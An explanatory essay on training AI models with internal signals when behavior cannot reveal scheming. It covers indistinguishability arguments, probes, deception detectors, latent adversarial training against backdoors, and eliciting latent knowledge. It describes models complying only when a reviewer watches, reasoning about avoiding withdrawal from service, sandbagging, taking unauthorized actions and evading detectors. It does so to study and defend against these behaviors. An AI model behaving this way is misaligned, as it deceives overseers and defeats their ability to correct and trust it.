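# Training AI Models on Signals from Their Internals When Behavior Cannot Reveal Scheming

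## Why outputs may not separate an aligned model from a scheming one

Developers shape a large language model's behavior mostly by scoring its outputs. People or automated graders judge what the model wrote or did, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A good score is evidence that the model behaved well when someone checked, but it is much weaker evidence about why the model behaved that way.

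The gap matters because a model might behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, which AI safety researchers call scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defined a schemer more narrowly, as a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power for itself or other AIs. His gut estimate was a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce such a schemer when applied to a goal-directed model that understands its own situation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming more loosely, as covertness combined with misalignment. Whether a schemer seeks power affects how dangerous it is, but detection is hard either way.

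### Two policies with the same reward

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, October 2026) reports a small experiment that fine-tuned the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to have four traits: it aims to maximize total help to all people over time, treats rules as means rather than ends, acts on calibrated probabilities, and knows how oversight works. None of the training material showed the model acting differently when watched.

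The model then works under business rules that disadvantage users. In one environment, it sells a product with a Free and a Pro plan and must push Pro on customers whom Free would suit better. A file in the environment reveals whether a reviewer is watching. A grader gives each episode a numerical reward based on task quality and compliance with the rule. Every training episode is monitored, so "comply always" and "comply only when watched" earn the same reward.

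Training does not separate an aligned model from a scheming one if both produce the same outputs, because the reward depends only on the output. Reinforcement learning on language models usually relies on a policy gradient. The policy, π(y | x), is the probability that the model produces output y given input x. The algorithm samples outputs and moves the network's weights in the direction R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x), averaged over the samples, which makes each sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward R(y). The update therefore strengthens whatever computation led to a compliant answer, whether that was "follow the rule" or "follow the rule while a reviewer is watching".

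### The argument from behavioral indistinguishability

Two models are behaviorally indistinguishable if they give the same outputs on every input the overseer can test. The argument then goes:

1. The overseer can test some inputs and not others, and sees only outputs.
2. On every input in reach, the aligned model and the scheming model produce the same outputs with the same probabilities.
3. Any score computed from outputs (a reward, a benchmark result, a human verdict) then has the same distribution for both models.
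4. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed score if the model is scheming divided by its probability if the model is aligned, equals 1.
5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the overseer's belief should not move.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. If aligned and scheming models are equally likely to pass a test, each pass multiplies the odds of scheming by 1, so the estimate is still 20% after the model passes 10,000 such tests.

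Behavioral tests can rule out models that misbehave openly. Suppose we initially think a model is 60% likely to be aligned, 20% likely to be scheming and 20% likely to misbehave openly. If it passes the tests, we can eliminate the last possibility, which leaves a 75% chance that it is aligned and a 25% chance that it is scheming. The probability of scheming has risen, but alignment is still three times as likely as scheming, just as it was before the tests.

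*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the argument. Its models may condition their behavior on a cue that correlates with being under evaluation, such as the style of a prompt. If two policies agree on every interaction the evaluation covers, for every value the cue takes there, they induce identical distributions over the data, and no decision rule that uses the data can tell them apart better than chance. More data from the same evaluation doesn't help. The paper calls the result conditional, not universal, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that there is a pair of models that match under test and diverge elsewhere. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the misaligned one.

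### Where the argument stops holding

Real models make mistakes. If a scheming model fails one test in 1,000 at random and an aligned model never fails, the scheming model has a probability of only about 0.000045 of passing 10,000 tests in a row. A model that passes them all would therefore lower the overseer's probability that it is scheming from 20% to roughly 1 in 90,000. If a scheming model instead fails one test in 100,000, the same record lowers that probability only to about 18.4%. The size of the drop depends on how the failure rate compares with the number of tests.

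Slip rates have been far from zero in the models researchers have examined. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming, reported that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of test episodes, and in 0.4% after training against such actions. He pointed out that a model could produce such a drop by learning not to deceive or by learning to recognize tests for deception. Over the same training, the share of episodes in which the model wrote that it was facing an alignment test rose from about 2% to about 5%. He thought this greater awareness of being tested probably explained some of the improvement, but very likely not all of it. Newer systems still get caught. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a UK evaluation in August 2026 in which agents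 running on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online. But slips by today's models are weak evidence of how often a model that is better at spotting tests would slip.

Some models may lack the ability to scheme. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposes tests of two prerequisites, working out one's own situation and reasoning around oversight, on the grounds that a model that fails them very likely cannot scheme successfully. This reasoning applies only if the model was trying to pass, and it offers no reassurance about a model that does pass.

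Overseers can also run a wider range of tests. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues told their two policies apart by running episodes without the monitor. After reinforcement learning, compliance in the sales environment was 95 percentage points higher with a reviewer present than without. They could do this because they had built the cue and knew what to remove. Results on standard safety benchmarks were more ambiguous. Scores for sycophancy and truthfulness did not change, but the implanted traits made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests and lowered its score on an honesty test. The researchers thought a developer would have been unlikely to discard the model over these changes.

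Making tests harder to tell from deployment limits how differently a model can behave in the two settings, and Santos-Grueiro's paper quantifies that limit. Let I be the information, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit), that the model's view of its situation carries about which setting it is in, and let V be the largest difference between the settings in the probability of any set of actions. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, V ≤ √(2I). With I at 0.02 nats, V is at most 20 percentage points, and it falls to zero when I is zero. But a genuine opportunity to escape human control will always reveal something about the setting. Nobody can safely offer one as a test, as Carlsmith observed, and a model smarter than its overseers is unlikely to fall for an imitation.

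Finally, training may favor one model for reasons other than reward. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over another when both fit the data. Carlsmith found arguments on both sides. Very many long-term goals would motivate scheming, while a well-behaved non-schemer's goals have to be fairly specific, which suggests that schemers are more numerous among high-scoring models. But a schemer has to spend extra reasoning on its strategy, and he guessed that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage from having a simpler goal.

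In the Kimi experiment, the same reward led to different policies from different starting points. Averaged over training runs, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 10 to 95 points in a sales environment, from 1 to 61 in a coding environment, and from 18 to 43 in one where the model had to withhold answers on certain topics. A control model without the implanted traits went through the same reinforcement learning and showed no such oversight-dependence in two of the three environments. In the third, policy-following explained the oversight-dependence it showed. The comparison is imperfect because the control had received far less fine-tuning, and the researchers had picked traits and task wordings likely to produce the effect. In some runs, the gap had begun to shrink with further training. An overseer who understood well how starting points bias training might begin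 with a 2% or 60% probability of scheming instead of 20%, but output scores that are equal for an aligned model and a scheming one would not change that probability either.

### Other places to look

If a model's outputs can't change our estimate of whether it is scheming, we need other evidence, such as internal signals. An internal signal is any score computed from a model's reasoning text, activations or mechanisms rather than from its final output alone.

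A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes on the way to an answer, can give different reasons for the same output. In one sales episode, a model recognized that the Free plan fit the customer but recommended Pro, noting that a reviewer was watching and reasoning that future visitors would lose its help if the company withdrew it from service. A model that merely follows rules would also recommend Pro, but would state a different reason. A classifier found such strategic reasoning behind 11% of monitored compliance in this environment before reinforcement learning and 99–100% after, though Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had not yet validated the classifier against human labels. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a case involving o3, which nobody had built to scheme. When asked to grade a transcript of its own deliberate underperformance, o3 sometimes answered honestly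 only because it inferred that it was being tested.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. At each layer, the activations for each word-piece form a long vector, h. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from this vector. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum, w · h + b, whose weights are learned from labeled examples. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier studies whose linear probes distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. A model may thus answer identically in both settings even though a probe can detect from its activations which setting it is in. This doesn't show that the model is scheming, since an aligned model can also notice a test.

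A model's mechanism is the computation that turns an input into an output. Santos-Grueiro uses a toy 10 × 10 grid with deadly lava tiles to show how agents with different mechanisms can pass the same tests. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava. Another checks the density of guardrails, keeping to a safe path if the density exceeds 0.9 and taking a risky shortcut otherwise. Both stay safe in every test, but reading the second agent's computation would reveal the guardrail threshold. Reading the computation of a network with billions of weights is a research problem. Researchers also disagree about whether an aligned model and a scheming one must differ internally in a way a detector could pick up.

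### Terms from training and detection

Much of the experimental work on internal signals uses preference training, which teaches a model to favor some responses over others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times, a grader scores every answer, and the update favors answers that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the average is 0.25, so the update makes the two more likely and the six less likely.

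The difference between GRPO and DPO matters a lot when training uses a lie detector, which is any classifier that scores how likely a response is to be deceptive. Under GRPO, a model can happen to produce a kind of lie that the detector misses, be rewarded for it, and learn to repeat it. DPO doesn't reinforce lies discovered this way because it doesn't score new responses that the model produces during training.

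GRPO and DPO usually keep the model close to a reference copy, normally the model before this training. GRPO does this explicitly with a KL penalty. Training maximizes reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's. DPO's formula includes the same β. A large β limits both good and bad changes to the model.

A detector scores each response and flags those above a chosen threshold. If it flags 80 of 100 deceptive responses and 5 of 100 honest ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. A flag is then 16 times as likely on a deceptive response as on an honest one, a likelihood ratio that outputs alone could not provide. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance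 across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor true positive rate at the very low false positive rates needed in a system that handles many responses.

### Three uses for a detector

A developer with such a detector can train on its output, by subtracting its score from the reward or using it to label preference pairs. They can instead keep it out of training and use it to decide whether to accept a finished model. They can also run it as a monitor in deployment, where a flag blocks a response or alerts a human.

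*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes checking a model during training from checking it afterward to decide whether to accept it. Inspecting a trained model gives the developer what the interpretability researcher Chris Olah called a "mulligan", a chance to discard the model and start over. Hubinger doubted that this would catch a deceptive model, which might try to trick the inspection tools, and thought the checks would likely have to be part of training to stop deception from forming.

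Over thousands of updates, training a model against a deception detector favors whatever lowers the detector's score. The score falls just as much if the model learns to deceive without being detected as if it stops deceiving. Using the detector as an acceptance test applies much less pressure because each use is one decision about one model, although a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is also optimizing against the detector. The test also needs less data, since one convincing case of deception is enough to reject a model but very little to train on. Using the detector to monitor a deployed model doesn't change the weights unless someone trains on the flagged transcripts.

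## Relaxed adversarial training: penalizing what a model would do on inputs nobody can build

Before turning to a model's internals, a developer can search harder for inputs that make the model misbehave. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person, a program or another model) looks for such inputs, and training then penalizes the model for what it does on them. The cycle repeats until the adversary stops finding failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied this to a classifier meant to filter out text in which someone gets injured, and introduced a tool to help the human adversaries. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) noted that classifiers trained this way remained somewhat vulnerable even to the kind of attack used in their training.

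### A trigger the adversary cannot produce

Random failures are the easier case. In the 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger considered a model that behaves acceptably on n training inputs and then handles m inputs in deployment. If every level of reliability is equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in deployment is m / (m + n + 1). After acceptable behavior on a million training inputs, that chance is about 0.1% over a thousand deployment inputs and about 50% over a million.

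The formula assumes that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and a scheming model would look for differences between them. Hubinger borrowed an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two primes that nobody is known to have factored. Checking proposed factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is beyond current computers. An adversary could understand this model completely and still be unable to write the input that triggers the misbehavior. If someone publishes the factors years later, the deployed model may well read them and misbehave.

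Any condition that is easier to check than to create would serve the same purpose. The model could wait for signs that the year is 2030, or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture in mathematics. In the last case, the adversary could not even show that a suitable input exists.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a class of inputs instead of producing one. A pseudo-input here is such a description, for example "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalizes the model for the predicted behavior.

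The overseer judges only whether the model would behave acceptably, which is a lower standard than doing the job well. Christiano wanted a standard of acceptability that would not make training much harder, even if the model had to meet it every time. A model that always met it and also earned a high average reward should be good enough. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest are acceptable under such a standard, but deceiving the overseer could count as unacceptable.

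Christiano also wanted limits on what the adversary could propose. If some situation would make the model behave unacceptably, the adversary should be able to describe it easily, but the model should also have a fair chance of behaving acceptably on every permitted description. That excludes descriptions like "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", which have the bad behavior built in. Hubinger replaced the exclusion with a probability: the adversary may propose anything, but a description counts for less if it is unlikely to come true. His penalty for a model M is

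L(M) = P_M(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) · P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy), with α = Adv(M).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is an input, and "x ∼ deploy" means that it comes from the distribution of inputs the model will meet in deployment.
- Adv(M) is the adversary's proposal for model M, a pseudo-input α. The statement α(x) is true if x fits the description.
- C(M, x) is true if M behaves unacceptably on x.
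- P_M is the overseer's probability estimate. Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of M, in the simplest case a person who answers the question with M's help. The same amplified system plays the adversary.

Suppose the overseer thinks that one deployment input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and that the model would behave unacceptably on 90% of such inputs. The penalty is 0.000001 × 0.9 = 0.0000009, which amounts to about nine unacceptable actions over 10 million independent inputs. The adversary looks for the description with the largest penalty, which may not be the most alarming one. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 inputs and leads to bad behavior 2% of the time gives a penalty of 0.000002, more than twice as much.

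If the estimates are right, L(M) is the chance that a deployment input both fits the description and leads to unacceptable behavior. It cannot exceed the model's total chance of unacceptable behavior, and it equals that total if every input that causes such behavior fits the description. The developer could skip the adversary and ask the overseer for the total directly. Hubinger thought an adversary might still help, because a well-chosen format for descriptions makes the overseer's work easier and the overseer's estimates provide a reward for training the adversary.

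### Why the overseer has to look inside

Testing can't measure the 90% in the example, because nobody can build an input that contains the factors. The overseer has to work it out from the model's internals. Hubinger listed what tools for this might need to reveal: what information the model has about the world, including information that doesn't appear in its output; what most affects its decisions; what it would broadly do in situations nobody can construct; and, if it searches over possible plans, what it is searching for. The overseer can ignore conditions that the model can't detect, because they can't affect its behavior.

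An overseer who can't see how a model works should stay uncertain about it, so a bad model can't earn a low penalty by being opaque. But a good model that is equally opaque gets the same high penalty. The scheme therefore needs a model that is capable, acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to verify that it's acceptable, and training must be able to find that model without too much extra difficulty. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition and thought the approach had little chance of working without a transparency method that meets it.

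He saw three ways to achieve transparency and expected to need some combination of them. Developers could inspect a trained model, reward a model during training for being easy to inspect, or choose an architecture that, for example, keeps the model's knowledge of the world separate from its objective.

### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training is a form of relaxed adversarial training that researchers can run today. The adversary changes the model's activations directly, and the altered internal state serves as the pseudo-input. If a network has a switch that turns on when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, an adversary that finds the switch can flip it while the model reads an ordinary prompt, without knowing the factors.

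Casper and colleagues split the network into f, which turns an input into activations at some chosen layer, and g, which turns those activations into an output. For training inputs xᵢ with desired outputs yᵢ, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δᵢ for the change to the activations and ℓ for the loss, which is high when the output is far from the desired one. The bound ε limits the size of the change. Training alternates between two steps:

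1. With the weights fixed, the adversary finds a harmful δᵢ by projected gradient descent. It computes which small change to the activations would raise the loss fastest, takes a step that way, and scales δᵢ back whenever it exceeds the bound.
2. With δᵢ fixed, an ordinary training update changes the weights so that the model gives the desired output despite the perturbation.

The adversary can find the misbehavior only if the bound ε is large enough. Suppose the switch is a single activation that stays near 0 on ordinary inputs, reaches 5 when the factors appear, and causes misbehavior above 3. With ε = 4, the adversary can push the activation to about 4 and expose the misbehavior, which training can then penalize, but with ε = 2 it can't push the activation past 3. The choice of layer also matters. An adversary that could change the last layer's activations without limit could make the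 model produce any word, so the output would not be evidence of the model's tendencies.

### The 2024 experiments

Casper and colleagues implanted trojans, or backdoors, hidden triggers that cause a chosen misbehavior. They then trained on clean data, comparing perturbations of activations with perturbations of inputs. For text, the input perturbations altered the numerical vectors that represent the words. They scored each method on its trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

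On an image classifier, when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, perturbing activations improved this trade-off by 68% more than perturbing inputs did. The advantage was only 1.5% when the trigger was a feature that occurs naturally in some images, which is closer to the kind of cue a scheming model might use. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%. With the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, perturbing activations removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on the other. In some configurations, every kind of training tested, including training with random perturbations, made a trojan more entrenched.

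Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used perturbations chosen to make a specific harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to prefer a harmless one. They tested Llama-3-8B with prompts that supply the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. These attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after refusal training with perturbations to both the word vectors and deeper activations.

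Their backdoor experiment is more directly relevant to scheming. They took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword, and tried to remove the backdoor without knowing the keyword. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. With the keyword "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, one model scored −6.95 originally, −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with perturbed activations. DPO alone had little or no effect on some of the other models and strengthened the backdoor in one of them.

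Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that their method solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a backdoor survives safety training. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they knew roughly what the hidden behavior was and used examples of harmful text to steer the perturbations toward it. A developer who worries about scheming may not know which behavior to target, and training with untargeted perturbations did much worse against some jailbreaks. They also tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

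They also trained models to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. Retraining closed 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when the unlearning had used perturbed activations, and 74.7% when it had not. Perturbing the activations made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it was evidently still in the network.

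### Later work

Work since then has mostly applied the method to refusals, jailbreaks and privacy. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studied how the method changes a model's internal representation of refusing. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used the targeted version as a baseline for a different defense. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applied it to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to stop them from leaking information. Researchers still seem to choose the size of the perturbations by trial and error. The jailbreak paper allowed a norm of up to 6.0 and the privacy paper 2.0, and Casper and colleagues had already found it hard to choose the size in a principled way.

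*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that adversarial training can teach a model to open with a stock refusal, so that it looks safe in ordinary evaluations but switches to a harmful answer a few words later under attack. The paper's remedy aims to teach the model to recover after an unsafe start. A scheming model could take a similar shortcut if training checks only how its answers begin.

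### Objections and replies

Some perturbed states could never arise from a real input. Training against them might waste effort, or teach the model to handle impossible states without changing what it does in the ones that matter. Casper and colleagues considered the adversary's extra freedom a strength, since it can reach failures for which nobody has an input. To keep the states relevant, they clipped perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch of data. But a cue that the model has never encountered might push activations outside that range, and clipping would then exclude the state the developer is looking for.

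Some evidence suggests that adversarial search produces more realistic internal states. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on artificial internal states and measured how much of the space of real jailbreak activations they covered. Coverage rose quickly for every family of attacks when an adversary generated the states, and barely rose without one. This is encouraging for jailbreaks, where researchers have real examples to compare against. Nobody has the corresponding activations for a scheming model that is waiting for an opportunity to act. Such a model's trigger might also be so well hidden in the network that no small perturbation reaches it, and there are theorems about hidden behavior that no efficient test can detect.

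The experiments also leave out Hubinger's weighting of each situation by how likely it is, since latent adversarial training allows any perturbation within the bound. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) moves partway back toward his weighting by arguing that limited training should focus on the prompts most likely to elicit harmful output. That makes sense for jailbreaks, but a scheming model's trigger may be very rare, and missing it may be very harmful. Hubinger acknowledged that some unacceptable actions matter more than others and suggested replacing the probability with an expected cost.

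Training for robustness might also make a model less capable. A useful model has to represent bad intentions, for example to predict what a fraudster will do next, and training against every state that resembles malice could damage that ability. The measured losses have been modest. In the Llama-3-8B experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 63.8% before training, 63.9% after refusal training and 61.3% with the perturbations added. Developers can limit the loss by mixing in ordinary tasks and penalizing drift from the original model, and the privacy paper's training objective does both. However, these scores come from short tests on small models, so they are weak evidence about performance on long, difficult work.

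Hubinger's scheme has a circularity that latent adversarial training avoids. The adversary's task depends on which situations are likely in deployment, but that depends on the trained model, which depends on what the adversary proposes. Take the pseudo-input "a message from another copy of this model suggesting that they switch off the logs". Suppose it would appear once in 1,000 inputs if training ignored it. Once the adversary proposes it, training removes the tendency to send such messages, the situation becomes very unlikely, and the penalty shrinks to almost nothing. The adversary then proposes other situations, and the tendency may return and make this one likely again, so the process might never settle.

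A developer can break the loop by asking what would happen if training stopped now and the current model were deployed. The estimate then depends on a model that already exists, regardless of what the adversary proposes next. However, the overseer must reason about a deployment that, at most points in training, will never happen. The developer could also drop pseudo-inputs and check directly for a property that would rule out scheming, such as not caring about anything beyond the current task, but this requires even more transparency.

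The most serious problem is that the overseer may get the conditional probability wrong. If the true figure in the RSA-2048 example is 90% and the overseer believes it is 1%, the penalty is 90 times too small. Such errors can be systematic, because training against an overseer, like training against a deception detector, can favor a model that misleads it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that all current machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack, even those that are superhuman in a narrow domain. That would include an overseer built from a language model.

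Hubinger replied that the overseer only has to catch problems along the path that training actually takes, before the model becomes able to fool it, rather than detect every possible deceptive model. Suppose a trusted earlier version of the model can oversee its successors for at least 1,000 training steps before any of them could deceive it. The developer checks the model just before that limit. If something is wrong, the developer can find where the problem began with about ten checks, using a binary search through the saved versions, and then restart training from just before that point in a way that fixes it. The method depends on knowing how many steps are safe, and a sudden jump in the model's ability to deceive would make that number wrong.

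ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is working on better estimates of what a model will do. It tries to derive a network's behavior from its mechanism and refuses to infer anything from samples alone, not even that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. An overseer with such estimates would not be fooled by a model that behaves well whenever someone runs it. Hubinger set a similarly high standard, requiring the overseer to know more about the model than the model knows about itself on the questions that matter for oversight. One way to try to meet this standard is to train a reporter, a component that reads a model's internals and answers questions about what the model knows.

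## Latent-knowledge reporters: rewarding what the model itself knows

In the ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts it represents internally but people cannot see. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries it out. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for the plan with the highest rating.

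Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters must rely on the footage. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera an old recording looks as good to them as a plan that stops the thief. But to predict that footage, the predictor almost certainly had to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but they wanted a method that works even if the system can fool every sensor.

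### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter to the predictor and ask it questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers train the reporter only on situations where people can be sure of the answer, such as those in which a weak AI chose the plan and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

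Christiano and colleagues tested this idea in a thought experiment. They assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person's has one for where the diamond is. A direct translator works out the value of the person's variable from the predictor's variables, here by searching the points in space for the diamond. A human simulator takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

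Their answers to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" might be:

| Case | Footage | Diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night (training) | Diamond on its pedestal | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft (training) | Thief carries it out | Gone | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering (training) | Thief tapes a photograph over the lens | Gone | No | No |
| Skilled tampering | Diamond on its pedestal | Gone | No | Yes |
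| Faulty image | Empty pedestal | In the vault | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last two cases, which can't go into the training data because people would label them wrongly. On the other three, both reporters answer perfectly, so they have the same loss. The overseer has the same problem with the reporter as with a scheming model, since two candidates agree on every case anyone can check.

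Labeling errors further favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator reproduces all 10 mistakes, while the direct translator loses points for answering those cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they thought developers could make such errors very rare, and that a method that reliably favored the direct translator with perfect labels would probably tolerate a few bad ones.

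### From answers to reward

A working reporter would let developers reward what happened to the diamond rather than what the camera showed. Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train a policy that proposes plans for the vault. One training step might go as follows:

1. A thief is at the side door, and the policy proposes four plans. Two of them lock the door in different ways, one does nothing, and one feeds the camera a recording while the thief takes the diamond.
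2. The predictor processes each plan. It predicts footage of a diamond on its pedestal for both locking plans and for the recording.
3. The reporter reads the predictor's activations for each plan and answers whether the diamond will be in the vault at the end.
4. The developer gives a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the update compares each plan with the group's average.

If people had rated the footage alone, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the recording would have scored 0.25 above the average of 0.75 and become more likely. With a direct translator, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the recording scores 0.5 below the average and becomes less likely. Nobody has to understand how the tampering works, or carry out the plan to see what happens. But if training has produced a human simulator instead, the rewards match those from the footage, and the policy learns to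 tamper.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that a reporter limited to plain facts could guide even very capable systems. People could ask it whether they will be safe, fed and free to think over the next day, and leave harder questions, such as which distant future is best, to their later, better-informed selves. Subtle manipulation could still corrupt those later selves without making any of the answers false, and Christiano and colleagues offer only a tentative idea for preventing this.

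### Strategies for favoring the direct translator

ARC's method is a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a conceivable case where it fails. One clear failure is enough to reject the strategy. This standard suits a problem that might appear only in systems more capable than their overseers, but the counterexamples below are therefore thought experiments, and they don't show how often training a real network would produce a human simulator.

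The builder can start by having people plan the tampering themselves and then label the cases, so that the labels are correct even when an onlooker would be fooled. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons like a very thorough person, checking for every trick a human could devise. It gets all these cases right but misses tricks that rely on physics people don't know. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but gradient descent might find useful patterns in the data far more efficiently than any process people can follow, leaving the predictor with knowledge its overseers lack.

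Christiano and colleagues concluded that training also needs some way to prefer one reporter over another when both answer every training question correctly. A common way to do this is to minimize

(loss on the training questions) + λ · (penalty),

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. If both reporters have zero loss on the questions, the one with the smaller penalty wins. Each of the following proposals is a guess about what makes human simulators more costly.

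**Complexity.** Penalizing complicated reporters can favor a direct translator, which only has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The penalty can favor the simulator instead when the predictor is large, because the translator grows with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The report illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. People in this world see only coarse counts of live cells and think in terms of objects such as gliders. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so an object with twice as many cells takes twice as much storage. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator if the objects are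 large enough.

**Computation time.** To answer a question, the human simulator has to infer the likely causes of what the footage shows. The direct translator can look up a result the predictor has already computed, so a penalty on computation should favor it. However, a predictor with 10 trillion variables might spread the answer across so many of them that looking it up is slow, while simulating the human reasoning needed for the training questions might take little computation. Harder questions would help only if they were hard for the simulator and not for the translator, and some, such as decoding an encrypted message, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage.

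**Dependence on late activations.** The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. Suppose a thief hides the diamond's theft behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while a human simulator also needs the predictor to have computed the rip, which affects what a viewer will believe. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for the computation needed to produce the activations it reads.

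The breaker changes the order of events so that the thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and decides later whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is safe can stop early and get a smaller penalty. But it has then learned to answer "yes" even when the diamond is stolen and people are fooled, which is the case that matters.

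A direct translator relies on details of one predictor's internals, while a human simulator would work with any predictor that produces footage in the same format. Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors should therefore discourage the human simulator. But a human simulator can avoid the penalty by memorizing what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor follows from a few simple rules, as a simulation of physics might.

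**Consistency.** A human simulator may give answers that are plausible individually but odd when compared across many cases. Suppose a pattern of memory access, X, helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor represents this and estimates a 49% chance of tampering when X occurs. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they estimate a 1% chance. Both estimate a 1% chance that the vault actually stops the thief. When X occurs, the diamond will therefore look safe about 50% of the time by the predictor's estimate and about 2% by the human one.

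The human simulator explains the predictor's footage, in which the diamond looks safe half the time, as a person would. A person would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely, and either alone would explain why the diamond looks safe. Over many cases with X, the simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time and a successful defense about 25% of the time, but both together well under 1% of the time. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defense 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, which is consistent with independence. Penalizing the unexplained negative correlation between the simulator's reports would favor the translator.

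A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to cancel the correlation. To do so, it must determine which way people misjudge X, which seems to require running the full predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal the error. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, running this intermediate model takes very little compute compared with direct translation. Christiano and colleagues described this argument as far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

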